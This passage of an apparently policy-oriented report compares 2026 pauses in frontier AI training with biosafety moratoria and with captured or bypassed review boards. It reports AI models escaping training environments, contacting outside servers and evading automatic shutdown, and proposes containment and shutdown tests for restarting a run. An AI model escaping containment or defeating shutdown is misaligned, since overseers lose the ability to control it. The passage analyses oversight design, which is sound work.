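Amodei called the 14 days a small first step and an experiment. He would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

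### Which stops followed an incident

| Company and date | What stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for resuming, or work done during the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Incident | Two weeks | Securing and attacking the training environments, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra work that lacked stricter controls | Test results | Varied by job | Each job had to meet the new security requirements |
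| OpenAI, until 28 August | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Incident and test results | At least 10 days after OpenAI announced the hold | Validated safeguards, more evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Two incidents | Several weeks | System to block escapes, less internet access |
| OpenAI, from about 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Incident | Open-ended when announced | Validated fixes, more adversarial testing |
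| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Model fell short of the safety standard | No release planned | None announced with the decision |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Higher standard, no incident | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment |
| Anthropic, from 30 November | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | Concern about self-improvement | 14 days per model | Ends automatically |

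The three pauses that interrupted training most directly all followed incidents. The Astra restrictions and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra followed assessments of the models themselves, which is how capability thresholds and release gates are supposed to work. Only Anthropic's pretraining delay, the last of the training stops, clearly came before the training it affected. Nolan reported that Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, had already urged the companies after the summer pauses to act before losing control of their agents next time.

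The companies presented all of these stops as their own decisions. In its announcements, OpenAI attributed its stops only to "we". Under the companies' rules, OpenAI's leadership makes such decisions at OpenAI, and the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make them at Anthropic. Amodei described the pretraining delay as voluntary, and it does not appear to fall under either of the two commitments to delay that remained in Anthropic's policy.

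The US government was not pushing companies to do more. After OpenAI's September halt, President Donald Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes". Pressure came from inside the companies, where more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer pauses, although the incidents that prompted it are also enough to explain them.

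#### Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

In early September, Nolan described Anthropic as the second of the leading AI laboratories to reveal a pause, after OpenAI. By that count, none of Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek had announced one by then. Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system during outside testing, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report posted by the office of US congressman Ted Lieu.

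These four may have paused runs without announcing it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their summer pauses only afterward.

### Whether the delays are long enough

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's measures are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates how much time the 14-day wait would gain. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and he considers even this optimistic because that point might come after fewer generations.

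The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from legislators would yield 360 to 540 days on the same assumptions. Häggström criticizes Anthropic because it will not adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid that outcome, whatever its rivals do. He sides with those who want the companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a position known as SURA.

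Amodei had made Anthropic's case in the essay Häggström was criticising. He called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a lead of that length. Amodei opposes a complete stop because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from the technology, in medicine for example. He also argues that a leading company can move the rest of the industry towards safer practices. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of one such practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says makes those companies more interested in it. He admits that staying ahead also accelerates the whole field.

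Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a similar position in August, writing that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026)).

The disagreement is partly about whether anyone can build such systems safely, and neither Häggström nor Amodei can establish his view from the events of 2026. Häggström thinks the likely result is extinction. If so, losing a commercial lead is trivial by comparison, and only the danger from rivals could justify continuing. Amodei thinks careful development can make the risk very small, in which case keeping a careful company near the front has real value.

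Häggström's figure of 84 days also measures only the time gained, but how a company uses that time matters too. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, the LessWrong user RogerDearnaley objected to calling Anthropic's decision just a delay, because the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Two months of work by an extra hundred engineers may do more good than a longer pause in which nobody fixes any problems.

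OpenAI's record is the best available evidence on whether a short pause is enough. The company resumed its largest run on 28 August, after securing its training environments, and 23 days later another model escaped from one of them. The summer's work had improved detection but not made containment or automatic shutdown reliable. A longer pause might have exposed those faults, but only if the company had tested for them.

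Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, objects more to the pauses being improvised than to their length. He told Nolan that they were a good first step, but that frontier AI development needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. Anthropic's 14-day wait is at least predictable, since it applies to every new frontier model and staff know in advance when it will end.

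Whether 14 days is long enough depends on what Anthropic expects to check in that time. The six outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case spent about four person-months on it, or roughly 20 days each. A team of that size could not finish a comparable review in 14 days unless it started on checkpoints before training ended. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time to do the review and fix some of the problems it found.

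## Holding a stop and deciding when work may resume

Most of the AI pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, and the companies that wanted to resume wrote their own conditions. Biologists have much longer experience of stopping and restarting work, on recombinant DNA since 1974 and on experiments that make viruses more dangerous since 2012.

### Recombinant DNA, from a halt to graded rules

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. They often grew this "recombinant" DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, put off some of his work after a colleague warned that genes from a tumour virus might get into these bacteria and endanger laboratory staff. But Time's *Doomsday* reports that two years later other scientists were asking for materials to do the same kind of tumour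 virus work.

In their July 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in voluntarily pausing two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. They wanted the pause to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading, and they called for an international meeting early the next year to discuss these conditions.

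About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that most recombinant DNA work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

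| Level of risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazard and expect it to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that are unlikely to make an organism much more harmful | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates sprays |
| Moderate | Could produce an organism with significant potential to cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria |
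| High | Could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

A few experiments stayed off limits, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Berg and colleagues wanted the rules to be strictest at the start and to change as evidence accumulated.

The weakened bacteria could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Researchers who wanted to resume could develop these strains themselves, which gave them a practical way to earn permission.

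The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976, sixteen months after the Asilomar meeting. Donald Fredrickson, then NIH's director, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar had less and less influence on scientists by then. A voluntary stop may therefore need binding rules within about a year.

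#### Loosening the rules

The 1976 guidelines included no procedure for revision, although Fredrickson thought they clearly needed revision within six months. He regretted that the molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted more experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the standard laboratory strain was to start an epidemic. The revision did not take effect until January 1979, after public hearings and a long review by the health department.

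The new version of the guidelines included a procedure for making changes, and NIH then loosened the rules quickly. Judith Johnson (1982) lists the steps in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress. In January 1980 NIH reduced the precautions for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies. It relaxed the rules again that November, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12.

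In 1981, David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code without penalties. NIH's advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions that received NIH money.

By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated. Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had carried out millions of them without any documented harm to public health. This is good evidence that a funder can loosen strict rules in steps when work proves safer than feared, but weaker evidence about whether scientists would have kept to a pause if the early results had been alarming.

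Rules can also widen again. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards but would cut requirements for low-risk research (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)).

### Why scientists complied, and who had no say

Berg and Singer report that scientists universally observed the 1974 moratorium, although many objected to it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* attributes the success of self-regulation to scientists' sense of professional duty, their familiarity with NIH committees, and NIH's power to withhold money. Virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that very few people did this work in the 1970s, whereas the tools are now cheap and widely available. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they have no common funder that could withhold money from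 them.

NIH's guidelines were binding only on research it supported. Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies chose to follow them. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

At Asilomar, most of the people deciding whether work could resume wanted to do the experiments themselves. Berg and Singer say the organisers deliberately left ethical and legal questions off the agenda, partly for lack of time and partly because many applications seemed remote. The organisers also excluded biological weapons, according to the historian Matthew Cobb, cited in *spineless again*, a post by the campaign group Biosafety Now. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees the meeting's legacy as its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than its specific rules. The policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy argues that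 the meeting may have made it harder for scientists to consider global public concerns about new technologies (Ford School of Public Policy, *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, 2025).

Outsiders gained more influence later. Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing, which many scientists resented, before NIH issued its guidelines. In December 1978 the advisory committee gained 14 members, including six who were not biologists. Consultation slowed the revision, but Fredrickson thought it meant even the fiercest critics could not complain that nobody had asked the public. A 2025 meeting at Asilomar brought together 300 people from 25 countries, including representatives of Indigenous organisations, according to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026).

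### The bird flu papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. Supporters of such gain-of-function research hope it will help scientists recognise dangerous strains and design vaccines, while critics fear an accident or deliberate misuse.

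In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish two virus studies without details that could help someone repeat the work. The board changed its advice the following March after seeing revised manuscripts, and the journals published both papers in full. The viruses already existed when the board intervened, so it could only try to limit what other people learned.

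In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments. It lasted about a year because governments needed longer to set their rules. The researchers ended the pause themselves in January 2013, but asked colleagues in countries that had not yet decided on conditions to keep waiting.

### The 2014 funding pause and its successor

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread through the air. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, but the head of a funding agency could exempt a project judged urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause affected about 20 NIH projects. NIH later let between a third and a half of them continue, including studies of MERS in mice that could help researchers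 test treatments.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months. The health department replaced it with a review of individual proposals against eight criteria:

- Independent experts judge the research to be scientifically sound.
- The pathogen it would create is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits justify the risks.
- No safer method would answer the question equally well.
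- The researchers and their institution can work safely and respond quickly to accidents.
- The researchers are expected to communicate their results responsibly.
- The funding arrangement allows continued oversight.
- The work is ethically justifiable.

These criteria were demanding, but the agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether to refer it. Only about three projects reached the department's reviewers in the first five years. Researchers may have proposed little work of this kind, or NIH may have interpreted the definition narrowly. The reviewers could not tell which, because they did not see the proposals that NIH did not refer.

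One disputed grant went to EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that paid for experiments on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH staff questioned whether the funding pause covered the grant. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and NIH let the work continue on condition that it stop if an altered virus grew more than ten times as fast as the original. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with an altered virus had become sicker than those infected with the original. EcoHealth disputed this. NIH also said the viruses in these experiments were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have started the pandemic. The condition was a weak safeguard in any case, because NIH relied on EcoHealth to report a result that would have stopped its own project.

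### A new pause and a late policy

In 2024 the government issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump issued an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order also paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a "safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy" was ready (Axios, *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research*, 2025).

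Officials missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The new policy bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the consequences for society could be serious. The ban covers creating mirror organisms, which 38 scientists warned against in 2024. Projects that might fall under the ban need review by a new independent body. A researcher whose work unexpectedly appears to fall under it must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours.

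The pause continues under the policy until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed on 28 July that projects NIH had already identified would stay paused. The review body was due by 18 October and guidance to institutions by 17 November. Even if officials met both deadlines, a project stopped in May 2025 would have waited 18 months. Another passage in the policy gives agencies until January 2027 to issue their guidance, so researchers could not tell exactly when the pause should end.

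Critics also object to the definitions. The American Society for Microbiology said shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the vague wording will make it less clear which studies the government will support (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026)).

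### An end date or conditions

| Pause | Planned end | What happened | Who decided on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better evidence or containment, with a meeting early in 1975 | Most work could resume after 7 months | Mainly scientists in the field |
| H5N1 experiments, 2012 | 60 days | About a year | The researchers, after some governments had set rules |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Adoption of a new policy | 38 months | Government officials |
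| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | A new policy, due in 120 days | Still in force after almost 15 months, in late July 2026 | Government officials |

If a stop has only an end date, work can restart before anyone has fixed the problem. The flu researchers avoided this by extending their pause, but a company with idle chips might not extend its own. A stop with only conditions can last indefinitely, particularly if the people who must meet them lose nothing by being late. The recombinant DNA researchers could meet their conditions by developing safer bacteria, but a virologist whose work stopped in 2025 could only wait for officials to write a policy.

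A better arrangement combines conditions for resuming work with a fixed decision date. If the conditions have not been met by that date, the work stays stopped, but the responsible body has to explain why and set another date.

#### Who certifies that the conditions are met

The people who want to resume the work know it best and have the most to gain from a generous reading of the evidence. Under the 2026 policy, researchers make and sign the first judgement about their own proposals. A committee at their institution then helps assess the risks, and the independent body makes a recommendation. The funding agency still makes the final decision.

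The body's members must have no conflicts of interest, and their names will be public. The biologists Alina Chan and Kevin Esvelt have gone further and called for NIH to answer to an independent authority instead of regulating itself, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation.

The new body can also check projects that nobody referred to it, which the 2017 reviewers could not. Each year it may audit up to 25% of the declarations in which researchers say their work is not dangerous. If 8 out of 1,000 declarations were wrong, an audit of 25% would include about 2 of the 8. The chance of being caught may still deter false declarations, since researchers who make one can lose federal funding for up to five years.

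#### How exemptions grow

Exemptions tend to begin with the most sympathetic cases, such as the MERS studies, and each one becomes a precedent for the next applicant. The 2026 policy handles urgent work more carefully by shortening the review from 90 days to 30 instead of waiving it.

The policy has other large gaps. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks. The policy also does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concerns. It does apply if a federally funded scientist proposes to make the agent in a laboratory, but by then other people may be able to use the design.

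### How stopped work comes back

Many of the AI systems that Chappidi and Singh left out of their count of abandoned projects had returned in some form. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept operating them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped its Safe City video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis but kept the rest of its screening algorithm. Axon also returned to face recognition after its ethics board had gone.

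Resuming work can be reasonable. If facial analysis was the only harmful part of HireVue's product, removing it solved the problem. But a stop that covers only one product or city leaves people free to carry on elsewhere without addressing the original objection.

Work can also move to a supplier. In Chappidi and Singh's survey, people involved in three abandoned projects reported that outsourcing was cheaper or easier. One of the projects was the in-house language model meant to compete with industry. A company that refuses to train a dangerous model but rents a similar one saves money but does little to reduce the danger.

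Many respondents expected their organisations to revisit abandoned systems. Their conditions for doing so included "more time" and "better employee bandwidth", neither of which shows whether a system would be safe. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions for returning to a project and keep them up to date.

### A restart order for a paused run

A developer could put those conditions in a restart order, a document required before a paused run may continue. Suppose that on day 118 of the imaginary run described earlier, during reinforcement learning, the model contacts an outside server and the automatic shutdown fails, so staff stop the run by hand. The last checkpoint that evaluators tested is from day 110, so restarting from it would lose eight days of training.

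The order permits only reinforcement learning from the day 110 checkpoint, with a fixed list of tasks and tools and no internet access. All other work stays stopped, including work on copies of the model under other names, new runs that use the same rewards and tools, and equivalent work by contractors. Safety researchers who need the model sooner must apply for a separate order, and the developer publishes the number of these exemptions.

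**Conditions and evidence.** All four conditions must be met.

| Condition | Evidence | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have found and fixed the cause | They can reproduce the escape in a sealed copy of the environment, and the fix blocks it | Security staff from outside the project |
| Containment holds | 300 varied attempts to break out, all unsuccessful | An outside testing team |
| Automatic shutdown works | 60 unannounced drills, all successful | Internal auditors |
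| The checkpoint is safe enough to continue | New tests of dangerous abilities, and logs with no sign of earlier escape attempts | Outside evaluators |

If containment failed in 1% of attempts, 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. Sixty drills would give about the same chance of catching a shutdown mechanism that failed 5% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, so testers should vary their methods instead of repeating one attack. If a test fails, staff must fix the fault and restart the count.

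The chair of the review committee signs the order after at least four of its five members have voted for it. Project leaders present evidence but have no vote. The chief executive may keep the run stopped after the committee approves a restart, but may not restart it alone. Members who disagree attach their reasons to the order in their own words.

The committee meets 30 days after the halt. It can sign the order to resume work, set a new decision date and publish its reasons, or abandon the run. If it has not signed within 90 days, the run counts as abandoned, and the developer must begin again at the funding gate. The deadline keeps a pause from quietly becoming permanent, as happened with the SPICE balloon, and gives management a reason to pay for the repairs promptly.

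Approval expires at the next checkpoint, after ten days' worth of planned computation. It ends sooner if staff change the rewards, tools or network access, or if they cannot quickly show that a serious alarm is false. NIH (2026) has proposed approving institutions' biosafety assurances for four years at a time. A four-year term may suit a laboratory's standing procedures, but a model in training can change substantially in a week.

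## How reviewers are captured, bypassed or replaced

The restart order above would protect nobody if the company controlled the committee that signs it. A company can gain that control by paying the reviewers or choosing lenient ones. Without that control, it can still bypass the review body, replace its members or reorganise it. Some bad approvals happen simply because reviewing is hard and reviewers make mistakes.

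### Payment by the reviewed

Most American ethics boards belong to universities, but some are companies that charge researchers for a review. These companies need repeat customers, who like quick approvals. In 2008 and 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether such boards would catch a bad study. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, described the test to a congressional subcommittee.

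Investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) invented a medical company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a surgical product for women called Adhesiabloc. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports that they modelled Adhesiabloc on a real product whose sale the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had stopped. Adhesiabloc also matched several examples of significant-risk devices in the FDA's public guidance. The investigators sent three commercial review boards a deliberately vague proposal to test it on people.

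Two of the boards asked so many questions that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of the animal tests that the proposal mentioned, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. A member of the second board later told GAO that the study was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The third board approved the study unanimously after asking for little more than a simpler consent form. In its minutes, the board called the product "probably very safe". It believed a false statement that the FDA had already cleared the product, which a quick search of the FDA's public database would have exposed. It also never saw evidence of the animal tests.

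*An Overseer of Trials in Medicine Draws Fire* (Meier, 2009) identified this board as Coast, a company in Colorado. According to Kutz, more than 70 groups of medical researchers had named Coast as their reviewer when registering to seek federal money, and it had approved trials of experimental drugs for major pharmaceutical companies.

Coast openly advertised a 48-hour turnaround and offered a coupon for a free review, according to Center for Genetics and Society's *Human research subjects protection*. At the congressional hearing, Coast's chief executive called the test an "elaborate scheme" that had harmed the business, BioWorld (2009) reported. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that Coast announced in April 2009 that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies.

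GAO approached only three boards and picked them because their initial paperwork was light, so the test doesn't show that a third of commercial boards are as lax as Coast. Payment gave all three a reason to be lenient, but two still objected, so the test also doesn't show that payment always corrupts a reviewer.

GAO examined the industry again in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) and found that federal officials inspect few of the roughly 2,300 boards in the United States. One of the two responsible agencies aims for three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, it would need at least 575 years to visit every board once. The other agency also inspects boards, but neither agency had worked out how many inspections were needed.

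GAO also looked at how two large, for-profit boards had consolidated the commercial side of the industry, JD Supra reported. The members of Congress who had requested the study blamed private equity investors for worsening conflicts of interest, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2023). Consolidation could weaken review, since investors may push a board to work faster, but it could also make it easier to refuse a study, because a board with only one big rival has less reason to fear losing the customer.

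### Choosing a lenient reviewer

An applicant who expects a refusal may look for a more lenient board. Critics call this "IRB shopping", after the American term "institutional review board". If each board had a one-in-three chance of approving a bad study, an applicant who could try three boards would get an approval about 70% of the time.

GAO tested the demand for easy reviews by setting up a fake review board with invented officials and a mailbox instead of an office. It advertised "Fast Approval!" and flexibility to customers' needs. A real company sent in a proposal to add a clinic to a continuing trial that involved invasive surgery, and five more companies enquired. GAO told the first company that it could not help and destroyed the documents. Because the trial was privately funded and did not involve products that the FDA regulates, the fake board could have let the surgery begin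 without registering.

These companies may have wanted speed rather than leniency, and none is known to have come to GAO after a refusal elsewhere. There is little evidence of shopping. In 2002 the FDA considered making researchers tell each board about any earlier reviews of the same study. It dropped the idea in 2006, after the comments it received suggested that shopping was too rare to justify a rule. But researchers who shop successfully have little reason to tell a regulator, and the boards may not know. When GAO interviewed one of the boards that had objected to Adhesiabloc, its representative had to ask whether anyone else had approved the study.

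A register of every submission, including withdrawn ones, would let outsiders see when an applicant shops around for a favorable reviewer. Without one, they see only the approval. Similarly, if a frontier developer privately asks three testing firms for an opinion and publishes only the most favorable, outsiders don't see the other two.

### Telling capture from unreliability

A captured reviewer makes mistakes that favour the people under review, while an unreliable one passes some dangerous projects and refuses some harmless ones. Coast's approval alone is not enough to tell whether the reviewer was captured or unreliable.

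Other results of the GAO test point to plain unreliability. None of the three boards questioned the researcher's forged licence or invented career, not even the two that harshly criticised the proposal. The Department of Health and Human Services, which earned nothing from the deception, registered the fake board and accepted the fake company's assurance that it would follow the rules. Three employees handled about 600 such filings a month, or roughly ten each per working day, and officials told GAO that they did not verify the information. GAO had reported in 1996 that some boards spent only a minute or two on each review.

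Researchers have measured how unreliable review committees are by giving several of them the same proposal. For *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards* (1982), Goldman and Katz sent three deliberately flawed medical studies to boards at major American universities. The 22 boards that took part differed substantially in how they applied ethical, scientific and consent standards.

*Impact of Variation in Institutional Review Board Practice on an Observational Health Services Research Study* (2006) describes a similar result, which Green, Lowery and colleagues got by accident while seeking permission for one low-risk study at 43 clinics for US military veterans. One site exempted the study from review, 10 gave it a fast-track review, 31 required a full review, and one refused it as too risky. Staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on the approvals, or about 109 per site. Two boards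 insisted on changes that directly increased the risk to participants.

Nobody obviously stood to gain from these differences, so capture is a poor explanation for them. Some variation is legitimate, because communities differ and reasonable people weigh risks differently. But if some reviewers exempt a study from review and others reject it as too dangerous, at least one of those decisions is wrong.

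The United States has since reduced this kind of disagreement by requiring most federally funded studies at several sites to use a single board. This saves time, but it also removes the comparison that exposed the problem, since there is no second board to object if the first is lenient.

Committees could agree with each other and still all be wrong, so it matters more whether they protect anyone. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 studies of American boards. These contained plenty of evidence that boards vary in their decisions and speed, but almost none on how well they protect participants. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*, GAO concluded in 2023 that the two federal agencies still had not assessed the boards' effectiveness. Effectiveness is hard to measure because researchers would have to know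 what would have happened to people in studies that a board refused or changed.

An AI developer could test its own reviewers by giving a committee 20 safety arguments with a serious planted flaw and 20 sound ones. A committee that passes five flawed arguments and rejects five sound ones is unreliable, and may need more time or expertise. One that passes ten flawed arguments and rejects no sound ones is leaning towards approval. The developer could then present the same flawed arguments twice, once as part of a minor project and once as part of its flagship model. If the committee catches the flaws only in the minor project, more training will not help, because its members already know how to find them.

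### Committees that block harmless work

Many researchers complain that ethics boards are too strict. The veterans' study supports them. One board refused a project that 42 others allowed, and the approvals took more than two person-years of work.

A better-known case is a checklist for inserting catheters, the tubes that doctors place in patients' veins. About 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, used it to remind staff to take simple precautions such as washing their hands. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* that the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months.

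An ethics board at Johns Hopkins University had judged the project exempt, but in 2007 the federal Office for Human Research Protections decided that it was research on people and should have gone through a full ethics review and followed the rules on consent. The researchers stopped collecting data. After public criticism, the office said in February 2008 that hospitals could continue. The excessive caution came from the board's regulator, but other boards that watched the dispute had good reason to demand a full review next time, whatever they thought of the risk.

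Boards that applicants pay can still be too strict, because regulators hold them responsible for harm to participants but not for harm caused by delays. A board may therefore be lenient about requirements that would cost its customers money and fussy about paperwork that protects the board. Coast, for example, asked for a consent form that a ten-year-old could read but approved the product without seeing evidence that it was safe.

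Over-caution also makes good reviewers easier to remove. If a committee has held up harmless projects for months, management can present almost any attack on it as a way to reduce bureaucracy. Publishing how long each review takes and how often reviewers later change their minds would help outsiders judge whether that complaint is fair.

### Going around the reviewer

Microsoft and OpenAI set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. According to Microsoft, they defined capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or later deployment, and they used the process for models including GPT-4.

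Microsoft had nevertheless tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance, and reportedly against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reported this in its summary of a New Yorker investigation. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a directors' meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft first told The New York Times that the tests had not involved GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had.

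Microsoft could bypass the joint board because it already had the model, the search engine and the users, so it could start a test without anyone else's cooperation. Edmonton's police similarly began their body-camera trial before Alberta's privacy commissioner had approved it.

Futurism found that users in the India tests were complaining publicly about the chatbot's behaviour on Microsoft's own forum by late November 2022, more than two months before Bing's chatbot launched in the West. But these users could not tell which model they were talking to. When journalists asked in February 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The complaints therefore showed that a test was under way, but not that it had skipped a review.

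A public list of approvals that named the model, product and country would have let outsiders make that connection. A technical lock would be a stronger safeguard, because a product team that forgot to ask the reviewers could not run the model outside the laboratory until the review body released a key.

The known harm from the India tests was small, and the early model was far less capable than today's models. Still, the case shows how little OpenAI's directors could see of what the company was doing. A year later, some of them tried to use their strongest power, which was to fire the chief executive.

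### Removing the reviewer

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its directors had a duty to the organisation's mission rather than to investors. Few review bodies have had more formal authority over an AI developer. The board had six members: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever and the outsiders, a majority of four, voted to fire Altman.

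| Day in November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 | The four directors dismiss Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with the board, and remove Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigns. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. |
| Saturday 18 | Investors and senior staff press the board to bring Altman back, and talks begin. |
| Sunday 19 | Altman comes to the office to negotiate. The talks fail, and the board appoints Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, in place of Murati. Late that night Microsoft announces that it will hire Altman and Brockman. |
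| Monday 20 | Employees sign a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resign. More than 700 of about 770 eventually sign. Sutskever is among them, and says he regrets his part in the dismissal. |
| Tuesday 21 | OpenAI announces that Altman will return under a new board. Of the four directors who dismissed him, only D'Angelo stays. |

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it needed other people's cooperation for the dismissal to last. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, had rights to use its models and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, so employees could leave together and continue much the same work there. Many also stood to lose money, because investors were about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of OpenAI but lost nearly all its staff.

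The directors' announcement also gave no example of what Altman had done, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they couldn't check. Toner gave examples only in May 2024. According to PYMNTS, she said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed his involvement with the company's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. The last claim would matter most to a review body, because directors who don't know what tests a company runs can't tell whether it has skipped any.

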